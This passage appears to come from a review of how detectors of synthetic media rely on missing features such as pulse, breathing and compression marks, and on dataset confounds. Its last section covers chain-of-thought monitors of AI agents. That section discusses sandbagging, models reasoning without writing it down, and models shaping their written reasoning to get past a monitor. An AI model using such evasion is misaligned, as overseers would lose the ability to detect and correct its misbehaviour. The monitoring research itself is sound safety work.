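The DeepFaceLive fakes can have both the larger error and the higher correlation because the two figures measure different things. The error is the distance between two heart rates, while the correlation shows whether they rise and fall together. Suppose the driver's heart rate stays between 70 and 72 for a whole clip. A measurement that wanders randomly within that range is never off by more than 2, but its correlation is close to zero. A measurement that is always 3 too high has a larger error and a perfect correlation. For people sitting still, a moderate correlation of 0.57 is therefore compatible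 with an accurate heart rate.

In the recordings of the researchers' own participants, the strength of the pulse relative to the noise was about 27% lower in deepfakes than in real videos. A detector could look for this difference, but compression also weakens the pulse in genuine videos, so a faint pulse is weak evidence of a fake unless the examiner knows how the file was processed.

The results were less clear for older fakes. In those from FaceForensics++, a widely used test collection from 2019, the correlation with the driver's heart rate ranged from −0.23 to 0.91, and many of the extracted heart rates were implausible. Most of the fakes in KoDF, a Korean collection from 2021, had a plausible heart rate, but the researchers could not identify the driver videos, so they could not check whose pulse it was.

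The pulse in these face swaps comes from the driver video, not the training data. Co-author Peter Eisert says in *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask*, an article from the journal's publisher, that an attacker could add a heartbeat on purpose, but a fake can also inherit one by accident. The researchers had not tried to put a pulse into their fakes.

Face-swapped videos can contain a pulse even if the tool's developers never tried to add one. To make skin look right under changing light, they have to preserve small differences in colour from frame to frame, including those caused by the pulse. The assumption that the pulse would be missing had seemed safe because developers had no reason to model a heartbeat.

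In *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) repeated the comparison with other people and other tools. They used the programs FaceFusion and SimSwap to make 594 face swaps from two collections of face videos with sensor readings, covering 81 people. The average error in heart rate was 3.13 beats per minute for the real videos and 5.70 for the swaps. Much of the driver's pulse survived, though less than in Seibold's studio recordings, perhaps partly because the original videos were only 640 by 480 pixels.

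They also made 594 videos by motion transfer, in which a program keeps one person's appearance but copies another person's movements. The error was 12.51, about what one would expect from two unrelated people. They measured it against the pulse of the person whose appearance the program kept. The person whose movements it copied wore no sensor. The first person's pulse was therefore largely lost, but the videos may have picked up the second person's.

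A face swap can still be detected even when a pulse survives it. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir trained a detector only on pulse-related features, and it reached an AUC of 0.89 on face swaps, with an equal error rate of 18%. A detector that used only head movements, gaze and facial expressions had an AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing, because a face swap copies all of these from the driver. Combining both kinds of information raised the AUC to 0.93.

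Such a detector relies on how a face swap distorts the pulse signal and no longer tests whether a pulse is missing. This one was trained and tested on the same two face-swap programs, and another program may distort the signal differently or hardly at all. Even if the error rate were the same elsewhere, and real and fake videos were equally common, a "real" verdict at the 18% threshold would be right 82% of the time.

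### Blood flow across the face

Seibold and colleagues measured a single average for the whole face, but they suggest that pulse-based detection could still work by looking at how blood flow varies from one part to another. Blood reaches some parts of a real face later than others, so the colour of the forehead and the cheeks changes with slight delays that depend on the anatomy of the blood vessels. According to Eisert, current deepfakes do not reproduce these differences realistically.

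In a first experiment, an image classifier trained on maps of local blood flow from some of their videos reached an AUC of 0.874. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from a small group of people they filmed under ideal conditions. Ordinary videos would make the task harder, because a local measurement can't average out as much noise as one taken over the whole face.

The proposal also replaces the assumption that fakes lack a pulse with the assumption that they lack its natural timing in each part of the face. A face-swap program that preserved colour changes more precisely would carry over this timing as well as the average signal. This could happen without anyone trying to evade detection, since developers are already working to preserve fine detail. The driver's pattern might still fit the new face imperfectly, because the two people's blood vessels differ, but a detector would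 then have to recognise a much subtler mismatch. Seibold and colleagues mention only deliberate imitation of blood flow, which they plan to prepare for by adding such fakes to their training data.

### Faces animated from a single photograph

The driver video supplies the pulse in a face swap, so a fake made without one should be easier to catch. Talking-face generators need only one photograph and a sound recording. The photograph captures a single moment, so it contains no pulse, and the recording contains no information about skin colour. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *PulseGuard*, argue that pulse tests have their strongest theoretical basis against these fakes. They know of no talking-face generator that explicitly models a heartbeat.

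These generators could in principle learn to reproduce a pulse, since their training videos show living people. But leaving out such a faint signal barely increases the training loss, and compression may remove it from the videos before the generators can learn it.

Harraq and Aldwairi tested the idea on 590 real videos of 59 celebrities and 20,279 fakes from seven talking-face generators. They first ran DeepFakesON-Phys, whose AUC of 0.999 on face swaps fell to 0.576 on the talking faces. For one generator, SadTalker, it was 0.384, meaning the detector usually rated a fake as less suspicious than a real video. The researchers point out that the detector was trained only on face swaps, and that its first step, finding the face, often fails when a head is turned, so the result does not show that the animated faces had a pulse. But it does show that a detector can score almost perfectly on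 one kind of fake and still do poorly on another, even one that should be easier.

They then trained a new detector on the pulse signals of talking faces and tested it on people it had not met in training. Its AUC was 0.826 and its equal error rate 25%. The results differed widely between generators:

| Talking-face generator | AUC when the detector had trained on all seven | AUC when the detector had not trained on this one |
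|---|---|---|
| Real3DPortrait | 0.937 | 0.730 |
| EDTalk | 0.903 | 0.852 |
| SadTalker | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| AniTalker | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| FLOAT | 0.787 | 0.768 |
| EchoMimic | 0.758 | 0.656 |
| IP-LAP | 0.617 | 0.567 |

The detector must have relied partly on Real3DPortrait's own traces, because that generator was the easiest of the seven to recognise when the detector had trained on it but only the fifth easiest when it had not. If the detector had only registered the lack of a pulse, all seven generators should have been about equally easy to recognise, and the choice of training generators should not have mattered much.

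The fakes from IP-LAP were the hardest to recognise. Harraq and Aldwairi suspect that this generator stays closer to the original photograph, which keeps colours consistent enough over time to produce a regular, pulse-like signal. They did not test this explanation, and they could not establish that their detector responds to heartbeats at all, because other ways of extracting a signal from the videos worked about as well.

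Nobody has shown that faces animated from one photograph have a human pulse, so the assumption that they lack one may still be correct. But a pulse test can also miss the pulse in real videos, as when FakeCatcher labelled genuine clips of politicians fake. Failing to detect a pulse may therefore be weak evidence that a video is fake, even if the assumption is correct.

### Breathing in synthetic speech

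The difference between copying a signal and inventing one also matters for voices. Voice conversion changes a recording of one speaker so that it sounds like another. Text-to-speech starts from written words alone. *Every Breath You Don't Take* (Layton, de Andrade and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which voice conversion seemed to keep the original speaker's breathing pattern, much as a face swap keeps the driver's pulse, while text-to-speech failed to produce proper breaths.

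Layton and colleagues studied text-to-speech that the public hears. They collected audio versions of articles from four online news outlets, two that used synthetic voices and two that used human readers, for a total of 277 synthetic recordings and 56 human ones.

The researchers trained a neural network to find breaths, using ten podcasts in which people had marked every breath by hand. A breath is quieter than speech but louder than silence, and its energy lies mostly at lower frequencies. The network checks for this pattern every 50 milliseconds. From its results, the researchers calculated each recording's breaths per minute, average breath length and average time between breaths. A simple classifier then used only these three numbers to decide whether the speech was real or synthetic.

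The classifier, trained on one synthetic and one human outlet, correctly classified all 232 test recordings from the other two, 205 synthetic and 27 human. A large neural network that had performed best on a standard test of fake speech did badly on the same recordings. Before further training, it labelled 24 of the 27 human recordings as fake. After further training on the first two outlets, it labelled every synthetic recording as human.

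But the perfect score covers only two outlets, and the synthetic one may have used a single voice program. The breath classifier wrongly labelled 5 of 29 human readings from the training outlets as fake, so it could not recognise every human reader's breaths. The human recordings were also much longer, averaging 27 minutes compared with 6 for the synthetic ones, which gave the classifier more material for measuring breathing.

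Short clips contain far fewer breaths. People reading or talking breathe about 8 to 14 times a minute. If breaths came at random at a rate of 11 a minute, 40% of five-second clips would contain none. This is partly why Layton and colleagues avoided the usual research collections, one of which had 93% of its clips shorter than five seconds. They also expected their detector to do worse if synthetic speech began to include frequent breaths.

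Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of the idea in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*. They measured 36 properties of each recording: 14 of breathing, 16 of the voice itself, such as pitch and small irregularities in loudness, and 6 of tempo and pauses. They used about 82,000 English recordings, each at least 14 seconds long, from public research collections.

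The better of their two classifiers had an equal error rate of 21.4% when the training and test recordings came from the same collections. They then trained the classifiers on all but one pair of matching collections, one of real and one of synthetic speech, and tested them on the pair left out. The lowest equal error rate rose to 32.8%, from logistic regression, the simpler classifier. At the thresholds that give these error rates, verdicts would be right about 79% and 67% of the time, respectively, if real and fake recordings were equally common.

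Logistic regression gives each property a weight, so readers can see which values count as signs of a fake. A longer average breath counted strongly towards "fake", while more frequent breaths counted weakly towards "real". Many of the fakes probably contained breaths, or at least sounds that the program classified as breaths, because breath length could hardly have been such an important sign if synthetic speech had no breaths.

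The weights do not prove this. Several of the 36 properties measure nearly the same thing, so a classifier can give one a large positive weight and another a large negative one without either weight having a clear meaning. This seems to have happened with the measures of loudness. The program also fills in a typical value whenever it cannot measure a property, so a recording without breaths may have counted as having breaths of average length. Staněk and colleagues add that some collections contain only fakes, so the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart. In some speech collections, even the silence around the words is enough to identify the fakes.

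It would be tempting to read the two studies as a trend, with perfect detection in 2024 and one error in five recordings in 2026. They differ in too many ways for that:

| | Layton and colleagues | Staněk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech | Two news outlets | Many generators, from research collections |
| Length of recordings | About 6 minutes (synthetic) and 27 minutes (human) on average | At least 14 seconds |
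| Properties measured | 3, all about breathing | 36, of which 14 are about breathing |
| Equal error rate on sources left out of training | 0% | 32.8% |

The length of the recordings alone could account for much of the gap. A person takes more than 200 breaths in 27 minutes but only two or three in 14 seconds, too few for a reliable estimate of how fast or how regularly that person breathes. Testing whether synthetic voices have changed would require running the same detector on recordings of the same kind and length from both years.

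### Synthesisers that learned to breathe

More direct evidence comes from people who build synthetic voices. Staněk and colleagues found breaths with a program that Yang, Koriyama and Saito had developed to make breathing in synthetic speech more natural (*Frame-Wise Breath Detection with Self-Training*, 2024). Yang and colleagues planned to find the breaths in a large collection of audiobooks, mark them in the transcripts, and train a text-to-speech model on the marked text.

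For comparison, they trained the same model, VITS, on transcripts with no breath marks, and it still produced breath sounds. The readers in the training recordings had taken breaths during some of their pauses, and the model learned to fill pauses with the sounds that usually occur there. It learned these breaths from its training data and could not have copied them from an input recording, as a face swap copies a pulse, because its only input was text.

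The developers could not control where the model placed its inherited breaths, and some sounded hoarse. Yang, Koriyama and Saito asked listeners to rate samples with breaths on a scale from 1 to 5. Real recordings scored 3.92, the model without marks 3.34 and the model with marks 3.55, although the margins of error for the two models overlap. A detector that examined the sound or position of breaths might therefore still have recognised this model's speech.

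The marks also let the model produce some breaths in the voices of two audiobook readers whose recordings had no breath sounds, perhaps because someone had edited them out. The model must have learned these breaths from the other readers. Removing the breaths from one person's recordings may therefore not be enough to keep them out of a synthetic copy of that person's voice.

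## Was the feature missing because of generation or because of the test data?

A confound can let a detector separate real items from generated ones almost perfectly without measuring the feature its designers intended. The simplest example is image file format.

### Compressed photos and uncompressed fakes

Cameras and websites usually save photos as JPEG files. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding saves space but leaves faint marks, such as small jumps in brightness between blocks. Researchers who generate images for a test collection usually save them as PNG files, which preserve every pixel and so don't add these marks. In such a collection, a picture without compression marks is almost certainly a fake, but only because of the file format the researchers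 chose.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in all six detection datasets they compared in *Fake or JPEG?*. In one, the photos had been re-saved as PNG, but that does not remove the marks JPEG has already left. They focused on GenImage, which combines photos, mostly compressed at JPEG quality 96 out of 100, with uncompressed images from eight generators. They trained standard image classifiers on it, then compressed the generated test images. Even at quality 95, the classifiers labeled many more of those images real than before.

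Compression might have made the fakes resemble the training photos, or it might have destroyed the generators' traces. To separate these explanations, Grommelt and colleagues compressed uncompressed photos of real faces, which contain no generator's traces to destroy. They tested a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney:

| JPEG quality | Real photos correctly called real |
|---|---|
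| Uncompressed | 80.4% |
| 95 | 94.8% |
| 90 | 98.9% |
| 80 | 99.95% |
| 60 | 100% |

The detector labeled about a fifth of the uncompressed photos as fake and almost none of the heavily compressed ones. It cannot have relied on compression alone, or it would have labeled all the uncompressed photos as fake.

The researchers then retrained the classifiers on photos and fakes with the same JPEG quality. On test images compressed at a quality of 95, the retrained classifiers averaged 67% accuracy across all generators, compared with 54% for the original classifiers. Picture size is a second confound in GenImage, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size while the photos vary. Removing both confounds raised average accuracy on images from other generators from 72% to 83%. The original classifiers missed some real traces of generation because the file format and picture size were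 easier to learn.

### How the file format decided a detector's verdicts

DIRE, a 2023 detector, uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise and then reconstruct it. A classifier receives the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and the reconstruction. The designers expected the model to reconstruct generated images more accurately than photos, so a large difference would suggest that an image was real.

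Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, tried to compare DIRE with their own detector and found that DIRE classified almost every picture as generated, including the real ones. They traced the problem to a line of code that saved each difference image in the same format as the original picture. In DIRE's published data, the difference images were therefore JPEG files for real photos and PNG files for fakes.

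Ricker and his co-authors converted the fakes' difference images to JPEG and changed nothing else. The accuracy of DIRE's classifiers fell from nearly 100% to about 50%, because they called almost everything real. In another test, the researchers used 1,000 generated images and no photos. They saved the difference images of 500 as JPEGs and left the other 500 as PNGs. The classifiers called at least 99% of the JPEG half real and at least 99% of the PNG half generated.

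A confound like this can make a detector's performance appear to depend on the generator when it depends on the real photos in the test. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested DIRE twice on images from Stable Diffusion XL. DIRE's AUC was 0.995 when the real photos came from a collection of JPEG files, and 0.471 when they came from an uncompressed collection. File format does not explain all of DIRE's results, though. Its average AUC was only 0.534 with photos from a third collection, which they also list as JPEG-compressed.

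### Compression in recent tests

Photos and fakes can differ in how they were saved even when they share a file format. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which both were JPEG files. A JPEG file begins with a header that includes a table of the rounding steps. Among the first 250 images of each class, every photo had one table and every fake had another, so a program could have separated these images perfectly from the headers alone.

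Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, showed that the direction of the error depends on which class of training images was compressed. They trained the same kind of classifier on 800 photos and 800 matching images from FLUX. Compressing a test image pushed its score towards "real" when they had compressed only the training photos, and towards "fake" when they had compressed only the FLUX images.

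They distinguish this bias from a lack of robustness. If compression merely hides useful traces, a detector becomes less certain, and its scores for photos and fakes both move towards the middle. With a biased detector, both sets of scores move towards the same verdict. The researchers tested six recent detectors with compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and none was completely unbiased. For a detector called AIDE, JPEG compression shifted scores towards "real" but slightly improved accuracy on one pair of datasets, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the bias.

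Some detectors are not trained on real and fake examples, so they cannot learn such a difference. AEROBLADE, for instance, passes a picture through an image generator's autoencoder and measures how much it changes, since generated pictures usually change less. A confounded test set can still make these detectors seem better or worse than they are. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) audited several of them on 800 photos and 700 fakes from GenImage.

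When Zhou and Wang compressed all the pictures at a quality of 50, the AUC of one version of an AEROBLADE-style detector rose from 0.740 to 0.762. The photos had already been through JPEG compression, so the new compression changed them less than the fakes in this test. When Zhou and Wang saved every picture at a quality of 95 before the heavy compression, the rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and nearly all of the remaining rise came from one generator, BigGAN. The AUCs without heavy compression changed by at most 0.01, so for these detectors the confound mainly affected claims about robustness to compression.

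This correction is incomplete because the photos had now been compressed twice and the fakes only once. Grommelt and colleagues had warned that a second compression changes a picture again.

The audit also found an absence assumption that failed for a different reason. A detector modelled on RIGID adds noise to a picture and measures how much a neural network's description of it changes. It assumes that generated images lack the stability of real photos. At a moderate noise level, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were more stable than the photos, and the AUC was 0.408, worse than guessing. It was still 0.400 after Zhou and Wang saved all the pictures in the same way, so the file format is an unlikely cause. With much weaker noise, the AUC was 0.534, barely better than guessing.

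### Can generators learn compression marks?

Most photos on the internet are JPEG files, so generators train on pictures with compression marks. These marks are similar in photos from many cameras, which should make them easier to learn than one sensor's fingerprint. If generators reproduced them accurately, a detector that treats missing marks as a sign of a fake would fail because the fakes had inherited the marks from the training photos, even though the original difference in marks was only a confound in the test data.

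Grommelt and colleagues write that diffusion models trained on compressed images produce marks similar to those left by compression. They cite *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023), which found more generally that biases in a training set can carry over to generated images when the set lacks variety. They also suggest that detectors trained on GenImage may distinguish real compression marks from a generator's imitation of them, rather than compressed images from uncompressed ones. They offer this as one possible explanation for why removing the confound slightly improved detection of other generators' images, but did not test it separately.

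Their own experiments show that any imitation of compression marks was far from perfect. Compressing the fakes in GenImage made the detectors much more likely to classify them as photos. The effect would have been smaller if the fakes had already contained convincing marks. The marks may be partly lost when developers shrink the training photos or when the generator's autoencoder compresses them.

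Finding JPEG marks in a generated image would not prove that the generator had learned them. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring left images from the generator Adobe Firefly out of their study because the files, although saved as PNG, had previously been JPEGs, so the marks came from storage. To show that a generator had learned the marks, researchers would need images taken directly from it, before any compression.

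### Silence in recordings of speech

The easiest difference for detectors of synthetic speech to learn was sometimes the silence before and after the words. ASVspoof 2019 is a widely used collection of real and synthetic recordings. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that its real recordings tend to have much longer silences at both ends. They trained a small neural network using only the length of the silence at the start of each clip. The network had an equal error rate of 15.1% on the test recordings, although it had no information about the speech.

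The researchers then checked whether more capable detectors also depended on silence. They trained and tested three networks on complete recordings and on recordings without the silence at either end. They also trained RawNet2, an official baseline in the 2021 ASVspoof competition, with and without silence.

| Detector | Equal error rate with silence | Equal error rate with silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
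| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |

In another test, they trained the LSTM on complete recordings and trimmed only the test recordings. Its equal error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Some of that increase could have come from testing the network on trimmed recordings when it hadn't trained on any. But the networks in the table that did train on trimmed recordings also did much worse, so much of the original accuracy must have depended on the silence.

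Silence is a less clear-cut confound than file format, because generation does affect it. Müller and colleagues explain that developers usually trim silence from the recordings used to train text-to-speech systems, since its unpredictable length makes training harder. The systems therefore learn to produce audio that starts and ends with the words. In a real recording, the length of the silence depends largely on when someone started and stopped the recorder and whether anyone edited the file afterwards. A detector that relied on this feature could call a genuine clip fake because a news editor had trimmed the silence.

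Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, compared how much of each recording was silent. In the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, silence made up about 40% of real speech recordings on average, and much less of the recordings from most text-to-speech systems, including two based on a model called Tacotron2. In another dataset, speech from a Tacotron2 system had about as much silence as real speech. The difference therefore depends on how people built the system and prepared the recordings, and is not a fixed property of synthetic speech.

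Voice conversion is different because it starts from a real recording. Its output had about as much silence as real speech, and two of the ASVspoof systems changed only the speech and kept the pauses from the input recording.

Trimming also removes sounds within the silence, such as breathing, lip sounds and faint microphone noise. Zhang and colleagues found that the amount of silence mattered most for detecting text-to-speech, while its content mattered for detecting voice conversion. The higher error rates after trimming therefore do not show that the length of the silence was the only cue. Müller and colleagues consider the content of silence a legitimate cue, because synthesisers may not be able to imitate background noise perfectly.

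### Pulse detectors that do not need a pulse

Harraq and Aldwairi built PulseGuard to detect faces animated from a single photograph, but could not establish whether it responded to heartbeats. Their follow-up study, *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), tested what such detectors measure. It used Celeb-DF++, a collection of celebrity videos with fakes from 22 programs, and took only the first 160 frames of each video so that differences in length could not help a detector.

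The first test used a crude colour trace, which averages the colour of the face in each frame and combines the red, green and blue values with a simple formula. A small neural network that received only this trace separated real videos from animated photographs with an AUC of 0.998. When its input came from RhythmFormer, a program designed to extract a pulse from video, the AUC was 0.869. If the network had been using the heartbeat, a better measurement of it should have made the network more accurate.

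Next, they took the crude trace from the background, where there is no blood. They also filtered the face trace to keep only heart-rate frequencies (0.7 to 4 cycles per second) or only faster changes (4 to 12 cycles per second). Finally, they shuffled the frames. The table gives the AUC in each case, and its last row covers the older collection FaceForensics++.

| Type of fake | Face | Background | Heart-rate frequencies | Faster changes | Frames shuffled |
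|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph animated to match speech | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.943 | 0.992 | 0.521 |
| Photograph animated with another person's movements | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.996 | 0.505 |
| Face swap | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.547 | 0.798 | 0.496 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.504 |

For animated photographs, the background was as useful for detection as the face. Shuffling the frames removed the signal, so it must lie in how the colour changes over time. Most of the signal was too fast to be a heartbeat. It was weaker in face swaps and in FaceForensics++, where much of the picture is real footage.

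Harraq and Aldwairi then altered the colour traces of videos animated to match speech, and of real videos, without retraining the network:

| Change to the colour trace | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% of each class |
| Artificial pulse added to fakes | 2.5% of fakes called real |
| Changes faster than 8 cycles per second removed from fakes | 97% of fakes called real |
| Heart-rate frequencies removed from real videos | 3.7% of real videos called fake |
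| Flicker at 12 to 12.5 cycles per second added to real videos | 99.8% of real videos called fake |

Adding a pulse to the fakes and removing the heart-rate frequencies from real videos both had almost no effect. The network was reacting mainly to flicker, in which the colour alternated from each frame to the next. At the videos' 25 frames per second, this pattern repeats 12.5 times a second.

This flicker is not simply a difference in file format, because the AUC stayed at 0.986 or higher after the researchers gave all the videos the same frame rate, resolution and encoding. To test whether animation causes it, they regenerated 199 real videos from their first frames with two animation programs. Each copy had the same person, movements and final encoding as its original, but the crude trace still separated copies from originals, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.93. When one of the programs rebuilt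 each frame from itself rather than from the first frame, the AUC was 0.58, which is too close to chance to count as a difference in a test this small.

Animating a still picture therefore seems to add flicker. Harraq and Aldwairi suggest that the generator makes small colour errors in each frame and that nothing keeps these errors consistent between frames. Part of what the detector learned is thus a real trace of generation, but that trace is flicker added to the fakes rather than a pulse missing from them.

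The detectors had also learned where the real videos came from. One trained on the crude face trace classified 99.1% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake, but only 1% of a set of YouTube videos collected for Celeb-DF in the same way as its other real videos. CLIP, a general-purpose image network, classified 86% of the real FaceForensics++ videos as fake, so the problem is not limited to pulse detectors. A network trained to tell FaceForensics++ from Celeb-DF using only real videos reached an AUC of 1.000.

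If a newsroom used the detector on footage from an unfamiliar source, it could therefore label nearly every genuine video "fake". Since the detector also gives that label to nearly every generated video, the label would not be evidence that a video is fake.

Reusing videos can further inflate the scores. In the official split of Celeb-DF++, every test fake shows a person who also appears in the training data. Harraq and Aldwairi measured the effect with a weak detector that combined a pulse signal with the texture of the lips. Its AUC was 0.929 when the real test videos had also appeared in training, and 0.634 when all the people in the test were new.

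The study's test set had only about 100 real videos, of nine people, and each class in the regeneration test had only 32 to 34 clips. The fastest flicker was much stronger in the original fakes than in the regenerated videos, so some of that flicker may come from the software that produced or saved the fakes. The networks resemble published pulse detectors but are not the same programs, and the researchers did not test FakeCatcher.

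### What a confound means for claims of inheritance

Suppose a detector recognises only JPEG compression. It would have an AUC of 1 on a collection of JPEG photos and PNG fakes, and 0.5 on pictures from a website that saves everything as JPEG. Someone who saw only these two scores might conclude that generated images now have the feature the detector was supposed to measure, even if the fakes in both tests came from the same generator. The lower score is not evidence for that conclusion, because the detector never measured the feature.

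For the same reason, a high score does not show that the feature is still missing. The network reached an AUC of 0.998 on animated photographs, but it would have detected those faces by their flicker whether or not they had a pulse. Harraq and Aldwairi had no sensor readings for the people in the videos, so they make no claim about whether the fakes have a pulse.

A detector's results can be hard to interpret even if it measures something like a pulse. RhythmFormer was more sensitive to the loss of heart-rate frequencies than to the loss of other frequencies, but its AUC on face swaps was 0.509, close to chance. The swaps may have inherited the driver's pulse, or RhythmFormer may have failed to find a clear pulse in the real videos. Seibold and colleagues' comparison with sensor readings is stronger evidence of inheritance because it did not rely on a detector's output.

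## What must a model's written reasoning lack for a monitor to trust it?

People who oversee AI agents have no measurement of a language model's computation as direct as the sensor readings that Seibold and colleagues used. Many instead rely on the model's chain of thought, and take the absence of any sign of misbehaviour there as evidence that the model behaved well.

### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

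A CoT monitor is usually a second language model. It reads the first model's chain of thought for a task, often called a trace, and answers a question about it, such as whether the model tried to cheat on the tests for a program it was writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model that the company released in September, compares monitors that read different things:

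| Monitor | What it reads |
|---|---|
| CoT-only | The task and the chain of thought |
| Action-only | The task, the model's answers and its use of tools, such as the commands it ran and their results |
| Full-context | All of these |

OpenAI runs full-context monitors whenever Astra uses tools. In its internal system, the most urgent alerts page the security team.

A model's actions alone often reveal destructive behaviour, but they reveal less about its intent. A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills, or it may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The wrong answers look the same either way, but the chain of thought may show which it is.

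Testers can measure a monitor's accuracy only on tasks where they know what the model did. In some of OpenAI's tests, they add a hint to a question and see whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. In others, a maths problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Testers may also check the result, for example whether a program cheats, and have the monitor predict what they found. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches with the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything.

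Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of its tasks and that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 tasks, 200 involve misbehaviour and 9,800 do not. The monitor flags 98 of the 9,800 and passes the other 9,702 as clean. How much a clean trace proves then depends on how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches:

| Misbehaviour caught | Cases missed, out of 200 | Risk of misbehaviour after a clean trace | Flags that are correct |
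|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 0.2% | 65% |
| 40% | 120 | 1.2% | 45% |
| 10% | 180 | 1.8% | 17% |

The risk of misbehaviour was 2% before anyone read the trace. A clean trace lowers that risk about tenfold if the monitor catches 90% of cases, but by less than half if it catches 40%. This is because a clean trace is 9.9 times as likely after good behaviour as after misbehaviour with the first monitor, and only 1.65 times as likely with the second. A flag from the second monitor is still 40 times as likely after misbehaviour as after good behaviour. As with the pulse test, when the monitor misses more cases, a clean result loses its value as evidence before a flag does.

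### What the model has to lack

A monitor can catch most misbehaviour only if the misbehaviour usually shows in the chain of thought. Anyone who trusts a clean trace therefore assumes that the model lacks three things:

- the ability to do the task without writing out its steps
- the ability to shape what it writes
- a habit of leaving out what matters

Korbak and colleagues (2025) argued that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument more precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

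If a model has to write out its steps and cannot disguise them, the evidence a monitor needs will appear whatever the model's habits are. Otherwise, the monitor depends on the model's habit of writing down what matters, and later training may change that habit.

### How much a model can compute without writing

Most language models are transformers, which run text through a fixed stack of layers once for each token they produce. Higher layers can use the results of lower ones, but they can send information back down only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next run. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one run allows therefore has to pass through written text.

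Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this limit as a number, the opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest calculation that a model can do between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens. They break the model down into simple operations on at most two numbers each, and count operations that can happen at the same time as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because four pairs become four sums, then two, then one. The exact depth is that of the shallowest such arrangement that gives the same results. Finding it is usually impractical, so they calculate upper limits. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the limit for a text of T tokens is:

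depth ≤ 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T

This comes to 4,490 steps for the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the length of a text adds only eight. The limit for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662. Writing raises the limit far more, because a thousand written tokens connect a thousand runs through the small model's layers, allowing a chain of up to about 4.4 million steps.

These figures are upper limits, and a model may use only part of its depth. Each step is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, so recalling one fact may take many steps. A monitor's designer therefore cannot use depth to determine which tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

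It is more useful for comparing designs. In a recurrent network, which passes internal numbers from each token to the next, the limit grows with the length of the text. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their final internal state back into the first layer instead of a written token. Such a model could reason at length without producing anything a monitor could read, unless someone found a way to interpret the internal states.

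The result depends on which points count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a written token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if developers have not since turned it into a code for internal states. Developers can apply this rule before training a model, so it can help them decide what to build. The paper finds that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. However, the measure stays the same even if later training makes a model's reasoning illegible, so the paper recommends using it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

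Direct tests show that models have become better at reasoning without writing it down. One kind of test uses questions that chain several facts, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the number of US states?" The model has to recall the number 50 and then the element tin, without writing anything in between. Models from 2023 rarely managed this. By late 2025, the best could answer many questions with two steps and some with three, but hardly any with four.

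GPT-6 Astra appears able to do much more reasoning than earlier models without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results are in the system card, gave models competition maths problems and allowed no written reasoning. It estimated how long a person would need to solve the problems that each model got right half the time. This was 3.6 minutes for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data. But Astra also does much better than Sol on newly written questions that require chaining four or five facts, so exposure to the problems in training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

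Around the time of the release, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth caused concern. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once per token. As Sheffield and colleagues note, OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the depth of the company's current models is "within a factor of two" of the depth of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

A factor of two could still explain an almost ninefold rise over a much newer model, because the two figures measure different things. In the question about tin, a model might work out the number 50 only in its upper layers, after the layers that hold facts about elements have run. Running those layers again would let it look up the second fact, even though the total depth had grown only modestly. This is a hypothesis about Astra, but if it is correct, a small increase in depth can greatly increase how much reasoning a model can do without writing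 it down.

### How well models control what they write

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test that measures how often a model can follow a user's instructions about its chain of thought. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction, such as to write only in lowercase, to add a given word to every sentence, or to avoid certain words related to the problem. OpenAI says that researchers would ideally study whether models with harmful goals of their own can shape their reasoning to get past a monitor.

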